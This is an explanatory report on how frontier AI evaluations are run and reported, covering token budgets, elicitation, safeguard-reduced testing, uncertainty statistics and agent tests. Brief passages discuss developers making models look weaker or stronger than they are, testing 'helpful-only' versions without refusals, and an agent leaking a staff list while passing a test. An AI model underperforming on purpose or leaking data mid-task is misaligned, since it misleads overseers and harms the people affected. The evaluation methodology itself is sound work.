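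UK AISI acknowledges that its study covered only cyber tasks, that the samples were too small for precise success rates, and that the researchers couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But another test of inference scaling supports the main result. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attacked two simulated networks, and performance again rose with the logarithm of compute, with no plateau.

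An evaluator therefore has to say "the model did not break into this network within 2 million tokens" rather than "the model can't break into this network". A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure doesn't establish an upper limit on its ability if scores are still climbing at that budget.

The token budget has an especially large effect on time horizons. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR usually uses 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. No model that UK AISI tested could complete one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Progress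 also looked faster at the higher budget, where the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size at the top is a rough estimate because the 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when UK AISI published its earlier horizons, so the new figure is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks. UK AISI had also said, as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons.

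### Where more computing stops helping

UK AISI researchers then looked beyond cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was right. The table shows the average gain from using a much larger budget than the usual published one.

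| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
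| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains have margins of error of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. Larger budgets can still help with coding, despite the small gains for software. When UK AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Many published coding tests already allow enough tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

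A July note on metrics from METR (2026) draws a practical rule from this sort of difference. If extra spending hardly changes the score, the raw score is fine, given a reasonable budget. If it changes the score a lot, the metric has to account for spending. An evaluator can find out which case applies by running a few tasks at two or three budgets, which seems worth the small effort.

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and did not tune it to each benchmark. This makes their comparison cleaner, but a better scaffold might have produced gains where they found none, even on HealthBench.

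### Counting attempts

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the budget does. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. Over five attempts, its average score is 30%, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which evaluators call pass@5, is 83%. "Five trials" could describe either measure, so a report needs to give both the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results.

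The right rule depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. A hacker knows at once when a password works, so one success in five attempts is enough. A chemist who receives five different answers about a synthesis may not know which to trust, so 30% is the accurate figure for that chemist.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of a related choice, whether to let the model submit again after a wrong answer. Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when it didn't. But the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one was. Without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then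 abandoned it.

Evaluators can also spend the same total budget on one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved about 42% of the questions in one long attempt. With the budget split across ten shorter attempts, at least one attempt succeeded on about 61%. The advantage of splitting was smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one.

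### METR's guidance and the developers' cards

METR's 2024 guidelines are the most detailed public attempt to define when an evaluator has done enough elicitation. The evaluator sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. The evaluator must fix spurious failures and should make a good-faith effort during tuning to fix "real" ones, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Any real failures that remain in the final test count against the model. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task would cause problems on another. For example, a model that checks each step very carefully may run out of tokens. Tuning can stop once the evaluator has dealt with the five biggest causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing.

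The Network allows evaluators to rerun tests after finding bugs. METR also lets them repair a spurious failure in the final test and continue, or count the attempt as a success. This gives the evaluator a lot of discretion, and METR's only safeguard is to treat a score that falls after reruns as a sign of gaming. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where the main fear is that a developer will make its model look weaker than it is. But a developer advertising a coding model wants it to look stronger, and METR's rule would let that developer turn failures into passes.

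METR also asks evaluators to compare scores on the tuning tasks and the final tasks, because a much higher score on the tuning tasks suggests overfitting. At the end, the evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it. In 2024 METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and called its recommendations informed guesses, so they are better read as a proposal than as a description of its practice.

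METR's recent work shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the developer. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with verifiable answers (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*). It relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR used the model through an interface that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Another evaluator could perhaps repeat the contest, but could not repeat the rest of the evaluation.

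One complication in the developers' cards is effort, a setting on many current models for how much they reason before they answer. Anthropic said its Claude Fable 5 led the other frontier models "even at medium effort" on FrontierCode, the coding benchmark that Cognition later updated. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that went through the system card, Fable 5's scores on the benchmark's Diamond set ranged from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 or 6% at every setting. If those figures are right, effort didn't change which model scored higher, but it changed the lead from about twofold to more than fivefold.

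A model doesn't always perform best at its maximum effort setting. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, Anthropic first reported that Fable had done best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Two days later, it openly corrected this to high effort. The error was minor, but anyone trying to repeat the result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

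jc-aiwiki, an anonymous summary of the same card, says that the main capability results were averages over five trials at maximum effort. These details matter, and many reports still omit such things. UK AISI says that some organisations now disclose their limits on tokens, time and cost, but not consistently. To repeat a score, though, an outsider would also need the prompts, the scaffold and the budget. To judge whether the developer had overfitted, the outsider would need to know how many configurations it tried and on which questions, which is why the Network asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as those they kept.

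McFadyen and colleagues come closer to this standard by publishing the prompts, the budgets, the limit on submissions and the rule for stopping a model that keeps giving the same answer. Another laboratory could rerun much of their work on the public benchmarks, though not on UK AISI's private cyber tasks.

The Network adds that two companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money or lets it read less text at once. An evaluator who copied every prompt exactly could still get a different score by buying access from a different company.

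### Testing with the safeguards reduced

A model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task, even if it could have written one. METR classifies ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them. This reasoning is strongest for models that anyone can download and modify, or that someone might steal. It also applies when users can get around a model's refusals through prompting.

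Developers therefore often run risk tests on a version with weaker safeguards. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports testing whether a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, could run an influence campaign by itself. The company also sells two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

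A score from one version can mislead people about the other. If Fable does badly on a cyber benchmark, its safeguards may be the cause, and the underlying model may still be dangerous if someone gets past them. A hospital that buys Fable after reading a biology score for Mythos may find that the safeguards block some of its legitimate questions. jc-aiwiki reports that most of the June results came from Mythos 5, and that Fable scored slightly lower where its safeguards were triggered.

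The Network asks evaluators to document whether the safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to bypass them and the effects of those attempts. For dangerous capabilities, the best evidence would be scores on the same tasks with and without safeguards. The gap would show how much protection depends on the safeguards working.

### Equal settings or the best settings for each model

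The strongest reason for giving every model the same prompt, scaffold and budget is that the evaluator can then attribute score differences to the models. UK AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens for this reason when it tracked time horizons. A new model given 50 million tokens would have looked far better than an old one given 2.5 million, even if the two had been equally good.

Equal settings can still favour some models over others. A prompt that an evaluator developed on one company's models may suit that company's next model better than a rival's. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually outperform older ones by a wider margin at large budgets, so an evaluator who caps every model at a small budget will understate progress.

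One reason to tune prompts to each model is that users do. A company that adopts a model will spend weeks improving its prompts, and a criminal group may do the same. But the scores then depend partly on the evaluator's effort. If a team spends two weeks on a model it knows well and an afternoon on an unfamiliar one, its ranking may reflect its familiarity with the models more than their abilities. It would remove much of this bias to give each model the same tuning questions and the same number of hours, while letting the final prompts differ.

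Evaluators can test models under the same settings to see which does better under those conditions, or test each model under its best settings to see what someone could get out of it. A government deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the second kind of test, and it hardly matters whether a rival received the same prompt. UK AISI adds that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A state agency and a teenager, for example, would not get the same result from the same model, so an evaluator also has to say whose best effort the test is meant to imitate.

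To track progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues propose running every model over the same wide range of budgets and comparing the models at each budget. This keeps the comparison fair without relying on one cap that happens to suit last year's models. It takes more compute than a single run, and the prompts may still suit one model better than another.

The chemistry company needs something in between. It will tune whichever model it buys, so it should tune both candidates before comparing them. Because its budget is the same for either model, it could set a price per question, find each model's best prompt and effort level within that price, and compare the models on questions it didn't use to develop the prompts.

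## Calculating and reporting uncertainty

Suppose the chemistry company runs its first candidate on 100 fresh questions, five times each, and 60% of the answers are right. If it repeated the test with the same questions, it might get 58% or 61%, and with a different 100 questions it might get 54%. Under Practice 3.1 of NIST AI 800-2, evaluators are asked to account for both kinds of variation. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that CAISI names two sources of variation that add together: the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items.

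Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose words. Setting it to zero doesn't remove the first source of uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing.

### One score with two intervals

How much the choice of questions matters depends on what the 60% is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. An outsider checking a developer's published score needs benchmark accuracy, while the chemistry company needs generalised accuracy because its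 staff will never ask those exact 100 questions.

To see the difference in numbers, suppose that the model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of 50 hard ones. Its average is 60%. The calculation needs two variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

- W, the variance within items, is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on an item. Here it is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.15.
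- B, the variance between items, measures how far those chances differ from one another. Both 0.9 and 0.3 lie 0.3 from the mean, so B is 0.3² = 0.09.

With n items and k trials per item, the standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ nk) = √(0.15 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Generalised accuracy: √((B + W ÷ k) ÷ n) = √((0.09 + 0.03) ÷ 100) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The company can therefore report 60% ± 3.4 points for these 100 questions, or 60% ± 6.8 points for the wider set of questions they represent.

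Real evaluators don't know the true chances, but they can estimate both standard errors from the results. For generalised accuracy, the company works out a score for each question, takes the standard deviation of the 100 scores and divides it by √100. The standard deviation already includes both sources of variation. For benchmark accuracy, the company uses only the variation among the five answers to each question.

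The same formulas show what other designs would have achieved with this model.

| Design | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 trial each | ±7.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| 100 items, 5 trials each | ±3.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| 100 items, 50 trials each | ±1.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 500 items, 1 trial each | ±3.4 points | ±4.3 points |

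Running fifty trials per question instead of five would cost ten times as much and barely improve the estimate of generalised accuracy. The company would do better to spend the money on more questions, if it can find good ones. The last design uses the same number of answers as the second but gives a much narrower interval for the wider set.

Evaluators can easily miscalculate uncertainty by treating five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 independent results. The resulting margin of ±4.3 points is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalised accuracy. A similar error arises when questions come in groups, such as ten about one experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment may miss all ten, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions.

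*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of detective-style reasoning, shows how much a small question set can add to uncertainty. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.08 between five runs of each main model. Accounting for the small number of questions, only 37, raised the uncertainty of a single run to ±0.17, so the questions alone must contribute about 0.15, nearly twice as much as the variation between runs. The ±0.17 is one standard deviation, so the 95% interval would be about ±0.33. A reported "±" is hard to use unless the evaluator says whether it is a standard deviation or a 95% interval.

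A human baseline needs an uncertainty interval as much as a model's score does. The same benchmark tested only five people to compare with models. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the designers were 95% confident only that it was at the 86th or higher.

### Differences between models

The company's second candidate scores 65% on the same questions, and its interval is also about ±6.8 points. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the company may still be able to tell the models apart, because an unlucky draw of hard questions would have hurt both. Suppose the second model's chance of success is 5 points higher on every question. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 5 ± 9.6 points. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, then averaging the results, narrows this to 5 ± 4.7 points, just enough to rule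 out a tie. Real models have different strengths, so the interval usually narrows less than this, but the company only needs to keep the results for each question to make the comparison.

Even then, a real difference between two models on one benchmark may not extend to similar questions. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For such a pair, an evaluator can report that one model scored higher on the benchmark without claiming that it is better at the subject.

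Comparing many models also increases the chance of finding differences that aren't real. Among 22 models there are 231 pairs, so even if all 22 were equally good, a test with a 5% false positive rate would be expected to find about 12 differences. Evaluators can correct for this with stricter tests. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends putting intervals on the ranks themselves, so that a leaderboard might list a model as "between second and sixth". This would be more useful to most readers than a column of standard errors.

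### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

NIST AI 800-3 goes beyond averages with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression that is common in educational testing and biostatistics. For answers that are either right or wrong, the simplest version is:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = θᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that language model i answers question j correctly. The logit function, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. For example, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. θᵢ is the language model's underlying capability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty, so a high θ and a low d give a high chance of a correct answer. In the second half of the formula, difficulties follow a bell curve centered on zero, and σ measures their spread. The regression is "mixed" because it estimates a separate fixed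 value for each language model but treats the questions as random draws from a larger population.

That last feature connects the formula to generalised accuracy. Once the evaluator has estimated θ and σ, it can calculate how often the model would succeed on average across the bell curve of difficulties. This average can differ from the chance of success on a typical question. If σ were 2, a model with an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty would average about 70% across all questions, because hard questions lower its chances by more than easy ones raise them.

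Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST compared three sets of estimates for generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and found similar scores in each. A simple average with its usual standard error gave the widest intervals, averages that used repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

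The GLMM also provided information that averages do not. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, which would interest the chemistry company. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different things are hard for people and models, or because some of the labels are wrong.

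Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it helps to separate W from B. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" involves judging whether arguments are valid. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent between tries, but their performance varied more between questions. The reverse was true for the fallacies. Someone trying to improve the penguin score could look for the questions that models keep failing. For the fallacies, asking several times and taking the majority answer might help more.

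These gains depend on assumptions. The simple version above describes each model's capability with one number, so a model that is strong in physics and weak in biology doesn't fit well unless the evaluator adds terms. Question difficulties also have to follow the assumed bell curve, and in the worked example they don't, because the questions fall into an easy group and a hard group with nothing between them. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than averages do, but says they also offer some ways to check those assumptions, which can expose problems with a benchmark's design.

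Generalised accuracy also assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of similar questions, which is harder to check. Simple averages rely on the same assumption. Nobody draws chemistry exam questions at random from the whole subject. Question writers use the ones they think of, and often discard those that current models answer easily. The interval of ±6.8 points measures the variation expected from random sampling out of a hypothetical pool of questions, not whether the questions from the company's laboratory belong in that pool.

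*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a larger regression model of the same kind. Several language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and the regression had a term for each language model, a term for each question, and a random term for each paper. Four of the language models did not differ significantly from the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not show that the five are equally good, because a test can also fail to find a difference when it has too little data.

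### Whether simple standard errors are enough

The case for stopping at simple standard errors is quite strong. They take one line of code, anyone can check them, and they are valid for generalised accuracy. The GLMM barely changes the scores themselves. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the interval is narrow whichever method is used. A team that currently reports no uncertainty is also more likely to adopt a simple method than a regression it doesn't understand. The Network asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification" in its guide and accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent.

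NIST accepts part of this. It says no single formula suits every evaluation, and its own comparison confirms that the simple method gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy. But it replies that evaluators often use this method without saying which accuracy they mean, and that the resulting interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also thinks the extra precision and the information about questions are worth having. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, GLMMs are most appropriate when a benchmark is not very large, when many models take it, or when the evaluator wants to know how hard individual questions are or where the variation comes from.

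The chemistry company has two candidates, so it can reasonably use the difference on each question and a simple standard error. A government office that runs 22 models on a small, expensive test has much more to gain from the regression. Both should state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. This is probably the most useful advice in NIST AI 800-3, and following it doesn't require a regression.

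*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a statistics tool for small AI evaluations. Its designers chose conventional confidence intervals over Bayesian ones, though they agree that Bayesian methods have advantages when there is little data. They also ask whether people given well-calibrated intervals would continue to ignore them when making decisions.

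### UK AISI and small samples

UK AISI has a stronger objection to simple standard errors, which is that the usual formulas rely on large samples. Solving one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results in each category. The problem is most obvious when the measured success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, the standard formula gives 0% ± 0, as if success were impossible, even though an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine.

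*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents UK AISI's alternative, a Bayesian version of the same family of regressions. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before the test, and uses the data to update it to a posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior. The regression is also hierarchical, with answers grouped by question, questions by subject and subjects by broader domain. Through partial pooling, estimates for groups with little data also use information from similar groups, which pulls those estimates towards the common average.

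With a posterior, an evaluator can state the probability that a model's true score is above a threshold. Suppose a government worries about any model that can answer more than 25% of the questions on a test of hazardous knowledge. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a score alone can't settle cases near the threshold, since few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. If a model answers 28 out of 100 questions correctly and there is no strong prior, the probability that its true score is above 25% is about three in four.

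The first demonstration of HiBayES used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The regression estimated the model's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall score at about 66%, midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. This correction is right if coding and reasoning matter equally, but averaging the two percentages would have given about the same score. With only two domains, the data contain almost no information about how much a third might differ, so the width of the overall interval depends heavily on the prior.

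The method is more clearly useful for agents. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a test of four models on GAIA, an agent benchmark, where the models solved many tasks either every time or never. The researchers compared several regressions and chose the one that best predicted this pattern. They then used it to estimate the effect of extra reasoning effort on each model, and found that it helped some of them.

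One of the paper's rules seems mistaken. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model gets 60% on 5,000 questions and another gets 6 out of 10. The second interval would run from roughly 30% to 85% and contain the first, although the second model could be far better or far worse. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator needs a narrow interval, close to zero, for the difference between them.

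UK AISI also uses credible intervals to decide when to stop testing. Its paper *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free add-on to UK AISI's Inspect software that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The size of the cut depends on how many runs the evaluator had planned, so a team that can attempt each task only three times shouldn't expect the same reduction. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop requires more data before it stops, because a single success at a dangerous task may be what the evaluator is looking for.

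*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) takes another approach to reducing the number of trials needed. It models the chances of success on different tasks as a mixture of a few overlapping groups, which would fit the clumps in the worked example better than a single bell curve. With five trials per task, its estimates closely matched a reference based on 80.

### METR's intervals on time horizons

METR's main result is a length of time rather than a percentage, so it needs a different calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula behind its figures:

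logit(p) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

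METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. This method draws a random sample from about 80 families of related tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the attempts at each task, and refits the curve to that sample. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon varies. The interval therefore includes both of CAISI's sources of variation and allows for the similarity of related tasks.

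The resulting intervals are very wide. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Few of the roughly 230 tasks were long, so the top of the range depends on a handful of them. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The longer horizons METR published in November come from newer, harder tasks.

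METR is unusually open about what its interval leaves out. The table gives its March estimates for leading models.

| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Likely effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% |
| Errors in the human task times | No | Correction might lower it by about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
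| Using only unpublished tasks | No | Usually 5–10% either way; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's estimated horizon even when the model succeeds on more tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks. METR also found a mistake in its own statistics, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Most such changes stay within the published intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

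*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* includes the complaint that METR's intervals are "egregious" and that its chart hides them. A reply on METR's behalf concedes that the intervals are large but attributes their width mostly to the choice of tasks, so that differences between models are generally significant. This reasoning is sound, and it is also the reason for subtracting two models' scores question by question. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't confirm from the intervals alone that the differences are significant. METR could help by publishing an interval for the ratio between two models' horizons.

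*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Such differences do matter, for the same reason that a model can have an 80% chance of success on a typical question but average only 70%. But a factor of ten seems too large. METR's own check included a rolling average of success rates, which makes no assumption about typical tasks, and the methods METR considered reasonable gave 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by about a factor of two.

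### Scores published without intervals

Most published evaluations report much less about uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the majority of reports gave only single figures, with no measure of uncertainty. Developers' system cards often say how many times a model took a test, but that number isn't an error bar. For example, the five-trial averages that jc-aiwiki reports from Anthropic's June card reduce the effect of variation in a model's answers, but they don't show how much the answers varied. Repeating a test also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

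Readers can roughly bound the missing interval. For ungrouped right-or-wrong questions, the standard error for generalised accuracy is at most √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), however many trials the developer ran. The top DualChem score, roughly 67% on 600 questions, therefore has a 95% interval of at most about ±4 points. For the same score on a benchmark of 100 questions, the limit would be about ±9 points. A developer claiming a 2-point lead on such a benchmark needs to show the difference question by question.

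This shortcut doesn't work for an index that combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, and a gap as small as the two points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 means little without an interval for the gap itself. Some of the uncertainty in such measures can only be described in words. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several of its metrics, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Those tasks are mostly missing from the data, so a narrower interval around the trend would not resolve this uncertainty.

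### Errors that more data won't reduce

An interval covers only what varied during the test. If the company used one prompt throughout, its interval of ±6.8 points doesn't cover how the results would have differed with another. In practice 3.1, as quoted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, CAISI acknowledges that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which a task runs, although these can shift the results. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure such shifts, for instance by reordering the data or simulating technical faults.

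For prompts, this can be done without collecting more answers. Suppose that changing the wording typically moves the company's score by 4 points. Counting that as a third source of variation widens the interval for a test with one prompt from ±6.8 to ±10.4 points. If the company instead uses a different wording for each of its five trials, the effects partly cancel and the interval is ±7.6 points. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* treats prompt templates statistically in the same way as questions, which lets an evaluator estimate how much performance varies between templates from a few trials of each.

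An evaluator could vary the scaffold too, but good scaffolds take time to build and nobody has a large collection to sample from. Naming the scaffold and limiting the claim to it is more realistic. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that more tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard. They can't if each model ran in a different scaffold, because they would only measure the combination of model and scaffold more precisely.

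Grader error is more misleading because it pushes scores in one direction. Suppose a language model grades the chemistry answers and accepts 20% of the incorrect ones while rejecting 5% of the correct ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would then score 65%. The interval for benchmark accuracy would extend less than 4 points either way, so it would exclude the true accuracy. Running more trials would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

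UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that language-model graders tend to favour longer answers and models from their own family. Its remedy is to add the grader to the regression. If people and a language model both grade some of the answers, one coefficient can show how much higher the language model's grades are, while the rest of the regression estimates how well the tested models did. The Network suggests using several graders and checking how often they agree. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, in which a language model grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator uses the gap between the two sets of grades on that sample to correct the overall score. If people checked 100 of the company's 500 answers and found that the language model's grades were 5 points too high, the corrected score would be 60%, with a wider interval because the correction is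 itself an estimate.

Under-elicitation is the hardest of these errors to express as a range. UK AISI found much longer cyber time horizons with a large token budget than with a small one. Resampling at the small budget would not have revealed them, because none of the attempts had enough tokens. A tool such as optstop has the same limit. It can detect that a score has settled, but the score may have settled well below what the model could do with more time or a better prompt. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should therefore report the interval along with whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

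## Testing agents with tools, budgets and repeated runs

Suppose the chemistry company also wants an agent that orders laboratory supplies. To test one, an evaluator builds a mock purchasing system with a stock list, supplier catalogues and a spending limit, then tells the agent to restock the laboratory for next month. The scaffold passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results to the model, which issues its next command. This loop repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on tokens, time or money. A program checks the orders in the mock system and records a pass if they match what the laboratory needs.

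Each action an agent takes affects the ones after it, so small error rates add up. If a job takes 18 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the job only about 70% of the time, unless it notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent can also do damage while passing a test, for example by emailing the staff list to a supplier.

### The settings of an agent test

NIST presents AI 800-2 as guidance on agent systems as well as language models. The Box Commons, a small organisation, writes in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the guidance covers agent settings including the scaffold, the budgets for tokens, time and cost, and the stopping conditions. The table applies CAISI's advice to the supplies agent.

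| Part of the test | Supplies example | Treatment in NIST AI 800-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | The loop, with commands to search the stock list and place orders | Evaluators choose and document it |
| Environment | The mock purchasing system | Its conditions may shift scores in ways the statistics miss |
| Stopping rule | The agent declares the job finished or reaches a limit | Evaluators choose and document it |
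| Budgets | 200,000 tokens, 20 minutes and $2 per attempt | Evaluators choose and document them |
| Repeated runs | Five attempts at each order | More runs cost more but reduce uncertainty |

Asking evaluators to document their budgets is sensible in general guidance, since a budget that suits ordering supplies would be far too small for a simulated cyberattack. But a documented budget can still be too small, as UK AISI's work on inference scaling showed. Evaluators also need to check how many of the failed runs ran out of tokens.

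The International Network left agent tests out of its guide because agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off computer environment in which an agent runs). Many of the guide's practices still apply to agents. For further guidance, it refers readers to a paper on building agent benchmarks, a Princeton study of reliability, METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2. These references therefore include both a US draft and work by that draft's main academic critics.

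### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon condenses many agent runs into one length of time. METR computes it in six steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and resources as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.
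3. It tries the new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures.
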